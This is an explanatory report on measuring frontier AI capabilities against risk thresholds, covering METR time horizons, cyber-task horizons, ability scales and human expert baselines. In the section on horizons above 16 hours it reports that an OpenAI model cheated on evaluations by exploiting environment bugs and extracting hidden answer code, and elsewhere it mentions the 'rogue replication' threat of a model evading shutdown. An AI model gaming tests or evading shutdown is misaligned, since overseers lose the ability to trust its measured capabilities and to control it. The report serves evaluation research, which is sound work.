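*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a task's length by timing people. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as possible. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. Each model then attempts each task six times.

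For each model, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ln h − ln t)))

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *a* is the slope. This is the ordinary logistic formula, with ln *t* as the difficulty and ln *h* as the ability. Because of the logarithm, going from a 1-hour to a 2-hour horizon is the same gain in ability as going from 10 hours to 20. Item response theory usually fits a slope for each task, but METR instead fits one for each model.

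METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from November 2025, at 2 hours 42 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes. These two numbers determine the slope, which is ln(4) / ln(162/30), or 0.82. The whole curve follows from it:

| Time a person needs | Predicted success of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 69% |
| 2 hours 42 minutes | 50% |
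| 8 hours | 29% |
| 40 hours | 10% |

The scale uses the time a task takes a person, so a model with a 2-hour horizon may finish a 2-hour task in a few minutes. The people METR times start each task without background knowledge. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, and expects someone who already knew the project to be faster.

### From 50% to 80%

Evaluators convert a required success rate *p* into a horizon by dividing the 50% horizon by (p / (1 − p))^(1/a). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the 50% horizon is 5.4 times as long as the 80% horizon. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's summary of the public frontier for early 2026 gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 1.5 hours, a ratio of 8.

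If a model's time horizon at a 50% success rate is eight times its horizon at 80%, it needs a 50% horizon of 320 hours to have an 80% horizon of 40 hours. That is three doublings beyond a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or about a year if horizons double every four months. A policy that mentions "a 40-hour horizon" without a success rate could therefore refer to either of two capability levels about a year apart.

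The 80% horizon is also the less trustworthy of the two. In a list of the method's limits published by METR (2026), a main author on its original paper notes that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and the bottom separately. If a new model does better on very long tasks but no better on short ones, the fitted curve becomes flatter and the 80% horizon can fall. The more capable model could then rank lower against a threshold set at 80%. He would prefer a more flexible curve, but the suite has too few tasks to support one.

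Time horizons at much higher success rates cannot yet be measured. Extending the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 99% success gives a horizon of about 36 seconds, but that figure depends entirely on the curve's assumed shape. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, every model would get a 99% horizon of zero.

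### The levels METR has called safe

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max connects time horizons to two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and "rogue replication", in which a model acquires resources, keeps them and evades shutdown. METR projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead from its past growth and took the 97.5th percentile, which gave a worst-case 50% horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It expected most reasonable versions of the calculation to stay under 20 hours, a level it called "still below what we consider necessary for a model to pose catastrophic risks" through either danger.

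The report doesn't give a horizon at which a model would become dangerous. Its 20-hour figure can be used to rule out danger, but a 40-hour threshold would need its own justification. METR's reasons for thinking 20 hours is safe also come partly from outside the scale. METR argues that a tenfold speedup would require close to full automation of engineering with little oversight, and that agents do worse in messy real settings than on its tasks. For example, agents that could solve hour-long coding problems made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine.

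Frontier models have since come close to that level. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is above METR's worst case for April 2026, although METR's projection covered only OpenAI's models.

### How well human time tracks difficulty

Using human time as a measure of difficulty assumes that tasks which take people equally long are about equally hard for a model. But METR's results for GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, show that tasks with similar human times can differ widely in difficulty for the model. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If its chance of success had been 50% on every task, six attempts at each would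 have all succeeded or all failed on only 3% of them.

Human time tracks AI difficulty much better over a wider range of task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (October 2026) reanalyzes METR's 228 tasks, estimating each task's difficulty for AI and plotting it against human time. It finds that the logarithm of human time is a good signal of AI difficulty overall, with a notable kink between 2 and 30 minutes. A threshold at 40 hours is far from the kink, but the curve used to estimate a model's horizon is also fitted to the short tasks, so error in their difficulty can change the slope and therefore the 80% horizon.

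Human time is a less reliable measure of AI task difficulty across different kinds of work. METR found that horizons were similar for mathematics and software but 40 to 100 times shorter for computer tasks that depend on vision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR also cites a counterexample from OpenAI's SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance software jobs, where a job's price didn't correlate with a model's chance of success. Price should be a decent proxy for engineers' hours, and METR's author writes that he still doesn't know why there was no correlation.

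*Think Fast* (2026) estimates time horizons for models that must answer without first writing out their reasoning. Its exponential growth trend holds when the analysis keeps only questions with real human solving times, and when it leaves out any one model. Doubling times ranged from 246 to 387 days across task categories, though the estimates are noisy and some categories contained few benchmarks. Human time seems safer for measuring growth than for comparing different kinds of work.

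The choice of people and averaging rules matters less. A METR author estimates that using an arithmetic mean would increase task lengths by about 25%, and that other conventions could change horizons by more. Top engineers at AI companies would be faster than METR's contractors. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, the horizon is wrong by that factor too, but this error is small compared with the error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

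Errors that grow with task length distort horizon estimates more, and most of METR's longer tasks have no human baselines. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* instead defines a model's horizon as the task length at which its success rate falls to that of people. On this definition, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 drops to 35.9 minutes if well-motivated people are assumed to do about twice as well as METR's contractors on the longest tasks.

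### Cyber horizons

Three groups have used the method for offensive security work:

| | Peters, June 2025 | UK AISI, 2026 | Lyptus Research, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Five benchmarks, mostly competition puzzles | Its own suite of narrow cyber tasks | 291 tasks |
| Source of human times | Largely AI-assisted estimates | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest | Ten professional security experts |
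| Success rate | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Token budget per task | One attempt | 2.5 million | 2 million |
| Example horizon | 6 minutes for the best models | 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex |
| Doubling time | About 5 months | 4.7 months from late 2024 | 9.8 months from 2019, 5.7 from 2024 |

The horizons in the table can't be compared directly because they are measured at different success rates. Metavert puts 80% horizons at roughly a quarter to a tenth of 50% horizons on METR's tasks. If the same ratio held for cyber tasks, the Lyptus study's 3-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about 20 to 45 minutes at 80%.

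The token budget has a similarly large effect. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a larger budget in the Lyptus study raised a time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, equivalent to about ten months of progress at the study's recent doubling time. METR gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens per attempt and saw only a modest benefit beyond 5 million, so the right budget can depend heavily on the tasks and the model.

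UK AISI deliberately keeps its token budget low. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that without the cap, models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. The cap makes results comparable over time but understates what attackers could get from a model if they used more tokens. A cyber threshold based on these horizons would have to use the same 2.5-million-token cap, because a model with a 40-hour horizon under that cap would be far more capable than one with a 40-hour horizon without it.

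Even with the cap, the suite is nearly exhausted. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. Both models are far above AISI's earlier trend, but the tasks are too short to show where the models start to fail.

The trend looks fairly stable. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months in February 2026, down from 8 months in November 2025, and the newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons for software. The similar results give some confidence in the pace, though both estimates depend on small numbers of models.

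### First solve times

The human times in some cyber benchmarks come from competitions. Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, uses the first solve time, which is the time the fastest team needed. In *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) used these times as his main anchor for estimating the lengths of other puzzles. He later agreed with a reader that first solve times were less comparable with ordinary completion times, and thought this might explain much of the gap between his horizons and METR's. In *Extending Cyber Task Horizons* (2025), Peters also acknowledges that the study gave models a single attempt at each task.

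The gap between first solve times and typical times depends on how many competitors try a puzzle, so evaluators can't correct it by multiplying every first solve time by the same number. Suppose that a typical competitor needs 2 hours for each of two equally hard puzzles, and that times vary by a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. If 100 competitors try one puzzle and five try the other, the fastest times will be about 10 minutes and 39 minutes. With the same spread, a puzzle that typically takes 4 hours and attracts 100 competitors would have a first solve time of about 20 minutes, so it would look easier than the 2-hour puzzle that only five tried.

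First solve times can therefore put tasks in the wrong order. Teams in a competition also choose which puzzles to try first, so a late first solve may mean the strongest teams were busy elsewhere. Organisers could avoid most of these problems by recording how long every team worked on each puzzle, including teams that gave up.

The order of tasks matters when they mark increasing levels of danger. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked nine security experts to estimate how much AI would help attackers at different levels of performance on benchmarks that included Cybench. The experts' estimates varied more for harder tasks. If the tasks are in the wrong order, the experts are also estimating the effects of a capability that the benchmark misidentifies.

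### Above 16 hours

METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The Decoder counts only five tasks at least that long among the 228. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, its success rate on the five has a standard error of 22 percentage points. With the slope of 0.67 implied by the early-2026 frontier, a horizon estimated from those tasks alone would be uncertain by a factor of almost four in either direction. Including the rest of the suite reduces the error, but only by assuming that the curve keeps its shape.

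Cheating makes the problem worse. METR (2026) found in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, that the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The horizon depended on how METR counted these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
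|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, and that it didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. A threshold of 40 hours would have given opposite answers under the first and third rules. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but a model that passes a test by breaking its environment has also shown a skill that matters for cyber thresholds.

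Changing the tasks also changes the scale. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both its old suite, Time Horizon 1.0, and the current one. On a logarithmic scale, the new horizons rose 1.206 times as fast as the old ones (95% interval 1.021 to 1.390). So a tenfold difference between two models' horizons on the old suite would become about a sixteenfold difference on the new one. The sample is small, and leaving out each model in turn gave estimates from 1.126 to 1.275. A threshold in hours still needs to specify the version of the suite, just as a threshold in ECI points needs to specify the edition.

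Longer tasks would solve part of this, but a METR author points out that most months-long human work involves collaboration, while METR's tasks are all self-contained. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR staff member guesses that agents will have horizons of over 100 hours on this kind of software task by the end of 2026. The staff member also asks whether the concept of a time horizon starts to break down at several weeks of work. METR excludes jobs that people could split into independent pieces, so that a thousand 1-hour problems don't count as a 1,000-hour task, but work that takes weeks and can't be split this way is hard to find.

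### From horizons to general ability

Ho and colleagues connected their general ability scale to METR's horizons by fitting a straight line between ability and the logarithm of the horizon. They fitted it on about 60% of the models with METR results and checked it on the rest, where it explained 85% of the variation. The formula is

horizon = exp(3.69 × ability − 4.58)

The horizon must be in minutes, because GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives 181, which is close to the 137 minutes METR measured. A 40-hour horizon is 2,400 minutes, which corresponds to an ability of (ln 2400 + 4.58) / 3.69 = 3.35. One unit of raw ability is worth about 23.8 ECI points and GPT-5 has an ECI of 150, so a 40-hour horizon corresponds to an ECI of about 167.

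| 50% horizon | Raw ability | Approximate ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 2.91 | 156 |
| 16 hours | 3.10 | 161 |
| 20 hours | 3.16 | 162 |
| 40 hours | 3.35 | 167 |
| 160 hours | 3.73 | 176 |

Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. A 40-hour horizon at 80% success would need an ECI of about 180, if the 80% horizon stays at an eighth of the 50% horizon.

The general scale predicted horizons better than most single benchmarks. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, explained 75% of the variation, and the median across 18 benchmarks was 62%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified, which tests software engineering and should resemble METR's tasks most closely, predicted horizons worse than guessing the average horizon.

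The formula can be roughly checked against data from 2026. If the frontier gained 14 ECI points a year from GPT-5 onwards, it stood at about 158 in early March 2026, for which the formula gives about 11 hours. METR's estimate for the public frontier at that time was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 61 hours. The two are close, but any ECI value between 153 and 169 would have given a time inside that interval. A gain of 14 points a year also implies a doubling time of 3.8 months, close to the 4.2 months AISI calculated from METR's data.

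Claude Mythos Preview gives a weaker test because its score of 161 is on Anthropic's own version of the index, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 152. If a point on that version equals about one public ECI point, the 9-point gap implies a horizon about 4 times as long as Opus 4.6's 12 hours, or about 48 hours. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

The formula's error is large for setting a threshold. It leaves 15% of the variation unexplained. If the natural logarithms of the horizons had a standard deviation of 1.5 across models, the typical error would be 0.58 (1.5 × √0.15), which is a factor of 1.8 in the horizon or nearly 4 ECI points. The 40-hour cut score would then be 167, with a 95% range of about 7 points either way if the line stays straight. The formula also reflects METR's old suite, so evaluators who want to use it with Time Horizon 1.1 should refit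 it.

It is a strong assumption that the line stays straight up to 40 hours. The strongest model in Ho and colleagues' published table had a horizon of about 2 hours, and the cut score is 17 points above that model's score. The record ECI of 174 would correspond to about 124 hours, which METR's suite can't check. Converting ECI to hours would be most useful for models with horizons above 16 hours, where METR's own measurements stop being reliable, but nobody has tested the conversion there. Adding human-timed tasks of 40 hours or more would fix both problems by extending the suite and providing data for refitting the line.

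## Placing human experts on the same scale

METR's time horizons compare models with people by task length. Many thresholds instead refer to the performance of a particular group, such as OpenAI's novices or Anthropic's world-leading specialists. Evaluators can place such a group on the ability scale in two ways. They can treat the group's score on one test as the required success rate and convert it into a cut score, or enter the group into the calibration as one more test-taker and estimate its ability along with the models'.

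A converted score is the ability at which the curve predicts that a model will match the experts on that test. The experts' own position on a general scale could be much higher or lower, since nobody has tested them on anything else.

### Converting an expert score

The virology questions on which experts scored about 22% come from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Anterola and colleagues put GPT-5.5's score on it at about 52%. In log-odds the two scores are −1.27 and 0.08, a gap of 1.35. With a slope of 0.1 per point of ability, the experts' cut score is 13.5 points below GPT-5.5, or about a year of frontier progress. With a slope of 0.15, it is 9 points below.

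Three Claude models allow a rough estimate of the actual slope. Their ability values are on the Anthropic ECI, and the scores come from different reports:

| Model | Anthropic ECI | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 145 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 152 | 42% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 161 | 57.4% |

The best-fitting straight line through the log-odds has a slope of about 0.05 and puts the experts' 22% at an ability of about 131. That is 14 points below the weakest of the three models, so it is an extrapolation. A line through the two weaker models puts the experts at about 112, and a line through the two stronger ones puts them at about 138. Evaluators could narrow this range by testing older models that score near 22%. GPT-4o, from 2024, already scored about 30%.

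Experts score so low on the VCT partly because of its scoring rule. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer earns credit only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect one. Suppose every question had seven statements and people judged each one independently. To score 22%, someone would then have to judge roughly 80% of the statements correctly, and to score 52%, about 91%. Meeting a required success rate of 22% can therefore still take a lot of virology knowledge.

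Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) provides more recent scores. It compares 13 open models, including Beam, on four biology tests and gives an expert reference score for each test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, supplied at least three of these reference scores.

| Test | Text-only questions | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% (above the experts' median) | 48.5% | 59.3% |
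| VCT, 2026 version | 107 | 21.1% | 52% | 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% (above the experts' median) | 61% | 61% |
| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% (above the experts' mean) | 37.9% | 47.9% |

The VCT row excludes the 172 questions that need images, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for the full test. On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, all 13 models scored above the expert reference.

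Three of the four references are upper bounds. SecureBio reports that 33% on the molecular biology test exceeds the median expert's score, so a cut score converted from 33% is too high for the median expert by an unknown amount.

On the molecular biology and pathogen tests, experts answered only questions that matched their expertise, while the models answered every question. The expert reference therefore represents a hypothetical team that gives each question to the right specialist. A single expert would probably score lower on the full test, so a model could match every individual expert there and still score below the reference.

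The choice between mean and median also matters when a few experts do much better than the rest. If five experts score 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%, their mean is 20% and their median is 10%. At a slope of 0.1, using the mean instead of the median raises the cut score by about 8 points.

Anthropic's benchmarks for predicting and designing biological sequences used a percentile of human scores and the best participant's score instead. The best score tends to rise with the number of people who take the test. If experts' abilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 8 points, the best of 10 experts will on average be about 12 points above the mean, and the best of 100 about 20 points above. So a developer could make "better than the best human" harder to reach by recruiting more people.

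OpenAI uses TroubleshootingBench and an open-answer version of ProtocolQA, an older test of troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Anterola and colleagues describe TroubleshootingBench as only partly validated, because no other company uses it. An expert baseline on a company's private questions has the same limitation, because outsiders can't test other models or experts on those questions.

### Which experts

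According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, experts in the original GPQA study scored 81.2% on the GPQA Diamond science questions, and PhD-level experts recruited by OpenAI scored 69.7%. The log-odds are 1.46 and 0.83, a gap of 0.63, or about 6 points on the ability scale at a slope of 0.1. The gap is equivalent to roughly five months of progress at the frontier, and it comes entirely from who took the test and under what conditions.

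The higher score came from people who helped validate the questions. If a benchmark's creators keep only the questions that their validators answered well, the validators' score will overestimate how well any new group of experts would do. It might still be useful as an upper estimate.

GPQA questions have four options, and correcting both scores for guessing widens the gap slightly, from 0.63 to 0.71 in log-odds. The correction has a larger effect on non-experts. Skilled people who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 21.9% on the same questions, despite incentives to do well. That is below the 25% expected from guessing, so no cut score can be calculated for them. The test can't distinguish them from people who know nothing about science, so a threshold that compares a model with a capable novice would need easier questions.

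A written threshold also needs an expert group that matches its wording. Anthropic's lower biology threshold refers to people with basic technical training and its upper one to world-leading specialists, so converting the average virologist's 22% on the VCT would not give the right number for either threshold. Anterola and colleagues treat expert-level VCT scores as a precondition for their proposed biology threshold rather than a trigger, because models already score that high. Beam scored more than twice as high as the experts on the VCT, but Reflection AI classified Beam's biological-weapons risk as "Limited", which means that the model doesn't materially worsen the threat compared with similar open models.

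### Entering human groups into the fit

The Policy Lab added human groups to the model behind ECI, which Ho and colleagues had built. It collected human scores from published studies, sorted them into groups and treated each group as if it were another AI model. The lab did this because an ability of 2.54, for instance, means little to most readers, while "about as good as a domain expert" is easier to understand.

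| Group | Raw ability | Approximate ECI | Human scores used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | 96 | 3 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 120 | 4 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 144 | 3 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | 154 | 2 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 191 | 2 |

The ECI values here set GPT-5's raw score of 2.81 in this fit to 150 and assume that a raw unit is still worth about 23.8 points. Domain experts scored level with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this scale, the best models passed average humans in late 2022, skilled generalists in early 2024 and domain experts in 2025. The lab projected that models would reach the level of top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028.

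These results depended on removing 8 of the 38 benchmarks. With all 38, average humans ranked above both skilled generalists and domain experts. The removed benchmarks mostly test common sense and visual reasoning, which are easy for people but have been hard for models. The fit estimates difficulty mainly from model scores, so it rates these benchmarks as very difficult and gives anyone who does well on them a high ability estimate.

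Suppose a set of visual puzzles has a difficulty of 3, a science exam has a difficulty of 1, and both have a slope of 1. Average people take only the puzzles and score 80%, so their estimated ability is 3 + 1.39 = 4.39. Experts take only the exam and score 75%, so their estimated ability is 1 + 1.10 = 2.10. The experts would probably do at least as well as average people on the puzzles, but they never took them.

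More complete data would help only up to a point. If the average people also took the exam and scored 12%, that result alone would put their ability at about −1. No single ability value comes close to predicting both 80% on the harder test and 12% on the easier one, so the fitted value would match neither score. When the lab filled the gaps with its own guesses at the missing scores, most expert groups moved back above average humans, but the estimate for average humans was still too high.

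Each group's place on the scale rests on few data points. The domain experts' 2.54 comes from the two GPQA scores and 89.8% on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam. MMLU's creators estimated the 89.8% from top students' results, without giving the exam to experts. The October 2027 projection depends on two top performers with 90% each, the best player of GeoBench (a test of guessing locations) and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

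Some scores also don't measure what the fit assumes. The medallist's 90% and the 40% from a computer science student, who represents skilled generalists, cover all levels of the MATH benchmark, but the fit treats them as scores on the hardest level. The committee's 79.6% on a finance benchmark is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other. On FrontierMath, the committee's 35% counts every problem that any of several teams solved in four and a half hours. The fit compares this with a model's ordinary score, so the humans effectively get several attempts at each problem. Ten teams that each had an independent 4.2% chance on every problem would together solve about 35%.

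One reader of the study objected that models couldn't have broadly overtaken average humans, generalists and experts, since all three groups still have jobs. The lab replied that the levels apply only to closed-ended technical questions and don't mean a model can replace anyone at work. That is a fair defence of the numbers, but it is also a reason not to base a "domain expert" threshold on this scale.

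### Four abilities instead of one

In September 2026, the lab replaced the single ability with four and kept the benchmarks it had previously removed. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, and its expected score depends on the weighted sum of the four abilities minus the benchmark's difficulty. The lab named the abilities after the benchmarks that depend most on them: fluid intelligence (visual puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (long practical tasks) and legacy question answering (older tests that models have mostly saturated). The fit included nine human groups.

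The new fit predicted held-out scores far better than a one-ability version did. It also removed the conflict between puzzles and science exams, because a group can now be strong at one and weak at the other. The best models were probably above every human group on scientific knowledge. The gaps in the underlying scores are large, such as 80.9% against 43.3% for experts on a chemistry test. The lab thinks this lead reflects broad recall more than the ability to do science. Experts were still ahead on fluid intelligence.

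However, only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six scores. With so little data, many combinations of the four abilities explain the scores equally well. A score on one benchmark determines only the weighted sum of the abilities it draws on. For example, if two equally weighted abilities must add up to 3, they could be 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 0 and 3, and only a second test with different weights could distinguish these.

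This is probably why the lab's ten runs didn't agree about people. All ten found the same four abilities, but four of the runs placed the human groups differently:

| Ability | Average shift of the human groups in the four runs |
|---|---|
| Agentic capabilities | −2.71 |
| Legacy question answering | +1.58 |
| Fluid intelligence | +0.71 |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | −0.04 |

One ability drops while two others rise, as one would expect if the data constrain the combination better than its parts. The shift in agentic capabilities is about eight times the largest standard deviation that the lab accepted for most of the models in its forecasts. Few people have taken agentic benchmarks, so the fit has little data on that ability.

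The disagreement changes the forecasts. In the six majority runs, models pass committees of domain experts on agentic tasks by mid-2027. In the other four, models are about to overtake every human group, because those runs place the human groups lower on the scale. The majority runs also put the best models above average humans on fluid intelligence, while the minority runs put them below. The two groups of runs fit the scores equally well, so the six-to-four split isn't good evidence that the majority is right and might only reflect where the runs started.

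### What the imposed ordering does

To make the runs agree, the lab required some human groups to be at least as good as others on every ability. For instance, domain experts must be at least as good as skilled generalists, and a committee at least as good as one of its members. The lab left other pairs unordered, such as top performers and committees of experts, and didn't specify how large any gap should be.

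With the ordering alone, the runs still split into two different sets of abilities and predicted held-back scores no better than without it. The runs gave matching abilities only after the lab also nudged the estimates toward placing each new release in a model family above the one before it.

The lab required the fit to place experts at least as high as generalists, so the fitted ranking isn't evidence that experts are more able. The rule also constrains the experts' estimates where they have no scores. No domain experts took OSWorld, a test of using ordinary computer software. People unfamiliar with the software scored 72.4%, and they represent skilled generalists in the fit. Because experts must rank at least as high on every ability OSWorld depends on, the generalists' results set a minimum for the experts. How far above that minimum the experts are placed depends mostly on the fit's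 other assumptions.

The assumption is reasonable for knowledge of an expert's own field, but weaker for a virologist's ability to operate unfamiliar software or run a long programming project. An evaluator who wants a cut score for expert-level autonomous work should therefore test experts on that work.

### Levels defined by how many people succeed

Another approach defines the scale by people from the start. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a scale to help decide which models count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act. It is an external study written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre and does not represent the Commission's position. A question is at level 1 if one person in 10 can answer it, level 2 if one in 100 can, level 3 if one in 1,000 can, and so on. A model's ability is the level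 at which it succeeds half the time.

The approach builds on *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), in which a language model uses written rubrics to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each question demands of abilities such as logical reasoning or attention. Evaluators then plot a model's success rate against the questions' demand level for one ability, leaving out questions that demand more of some other ability, and fit a logistic curve. One model had an ability of 4.3 on a knowledge scale. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would cut its average score to below 40%, but would hardly change the ability estimate.

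These rubrics rank questions by difficulty, but only data from people can connect a level to a share of the population. Burden and colleagues report that o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, averaged 5.33 across the abilities they selected. In population terms, that score would mean o1 had an even chance on questions that only about one person in 200,000 could answer, but nobody has checked this by testing people.

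Checking the top of the scale directly is impractical. If one person in 100,000 can answer a question, evaluators who test 100,000 people have only a 63% chance of finding at least one who can. Burden and colleagues suggest testing people on questions of middling difficulty and extrapolating, or recruiting specialists to confirm that somebody can answer the hardest ones. The extrapolation has the same weakness as estimating the difficulty of a task that no model has solved.

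Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to connect the levels to the world population without any new testing. They took human results from five sources, including PISA, a schools study called TIMSS and a British reasoning test. They then gave language models the questions, the results and a description of the people tested, and asked what share of the whole world would answer correctly. Comparing these estimates with the rubric levels showed how much rarer success becomes with each level. The factor should have been 10 for every ability:

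| Ability | Factor per level | Share who succeed at level 4, if everyone succeeds at level 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of material | about 32 | 1 in about 1,000,000 |
| Attention | about 17 | 1 in about 84,000 |
| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge) | about 6.7 | 1 in about 2,000 |
| Knowledge | about 5.1 | 1 in about 680 |
| Comprehension and expression | about 1 | nearly everyone |

Level 4 means very different things for different abilities. Until someone corrects for these differences, a model at level 4 in both attention and knowledge is far more unusual, by human standards, for its attention than for its knowledge. For social cognition the line sloped the wrong way, probably because there were few hard questions.

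The estimates are only partly tested. Romero and colleagues checked whether language models could predict a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members. On a public reasoning test, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, compared with about 7 for reusing the subgroup's result. On TIMSS, the error was 12 to 16 points. The predictions there correlated with the true results at roughly 0.5 to 0.7, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' own results, so the models seem to have made the ranking of questions worse. Estimating the whole world's results is a bigger step than either of these, and there is no measured result to compare it with. Romero and colleagues also warn that the models have Western biases and that errors grew with cultural distance.

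A scale of this kind is attractive for capability thresholds because some of them are already worded in terms of rarity. Anthropic puts the number of specialists relevant to its upper biology threshold at perhaps hundreds. If there are 500 among the world's eight billion people, they are one in 16 million, or level 7.2 on a scale where each level is ten times rarer than the one below. That is above the top of the existing rubrics and too rare to measure by sampling the general public.

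The number of people who can answer a question can also be a misleading measure of how hard it is for a model. Few people can answer a question about a particular laboratory technique, mostly because few have ever studied it. Just as few may solve a hard logic puzzle, even in a group where everyone has had the chance to learn. A model trained on most of the published literature is much more likely to answer the laboratory question than to solve the puzzle. If the aim is to measure how much a model adds to what attackers could do, the relevant group is probably people with some training in the field rather than everyone alive. Burden and colleagues likewise say that the reference group should have education and expertise relevant to the ability.

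### The quality of human baselines

Most of these difficulties begin with the human data. The Policy Lab cites a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, which concluded that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support comparisons between people and AI. Romero and colleagues list the faults that such reviews keep finding: small samples of whoever was available, people and models taking different questions, and no statement of uncertainty. The baselines in the Policy Lab's tables show how varied the conditions are:

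| Benchmark | People tested | Score |
|---|---|---|
| VPCT (visual puzzles) | Three volunteers | 100% |
| SimpleBench (common sense) | Nine non-specialists | 83.7% |
| MATH | One computer science student | 40% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | Computer science students new to the software | 72.4% |
| ARC-AGI (visual puzzles) | Online crowd workers | 77% |
| FrontierMath | About 40 students and experts in teams, with internet access | 35% |

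Time limits can change what a test measures. The British reasoning test gives people two minutes for 13 questions, so a low score may reflect slow reading. Models usually have no comparable limit. In Reflection AI's tests, each model could write up to about 64,000 tokens per call, far more than a person could write in an exam.

Access to tools can affect both human and model scores. Reflection AI gave its models no tools on the knowledge questions, while the human teams on FrontierMath could search the internet. Experts with internet access can now also ask a chatbot, and if they do, the human baseline partly measures the chatbot's ability. That would be a particular problem for Anthropic's thresholds, which compare the present with a world that has only 2023's AI models.

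Experts who earn a flat fee for answering difficult questions may also stop trying. If bonuses and more time raised the virologists' average on the VCT from 22% to 35%, their cut score would rise by 6.5 points at a slope of 0.1, which is about the size of the gap between the two GPQA groups.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks developers who use a human baseline to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they had. Developers should also describe how the human test differed from the model's, and briefly justify summarising the two sets of scores differently, for instance with a median for humans and a mean for the model. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio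 benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three model reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences. It recommended that developers publish example questions and describe in detail how they elicited the model's answers.

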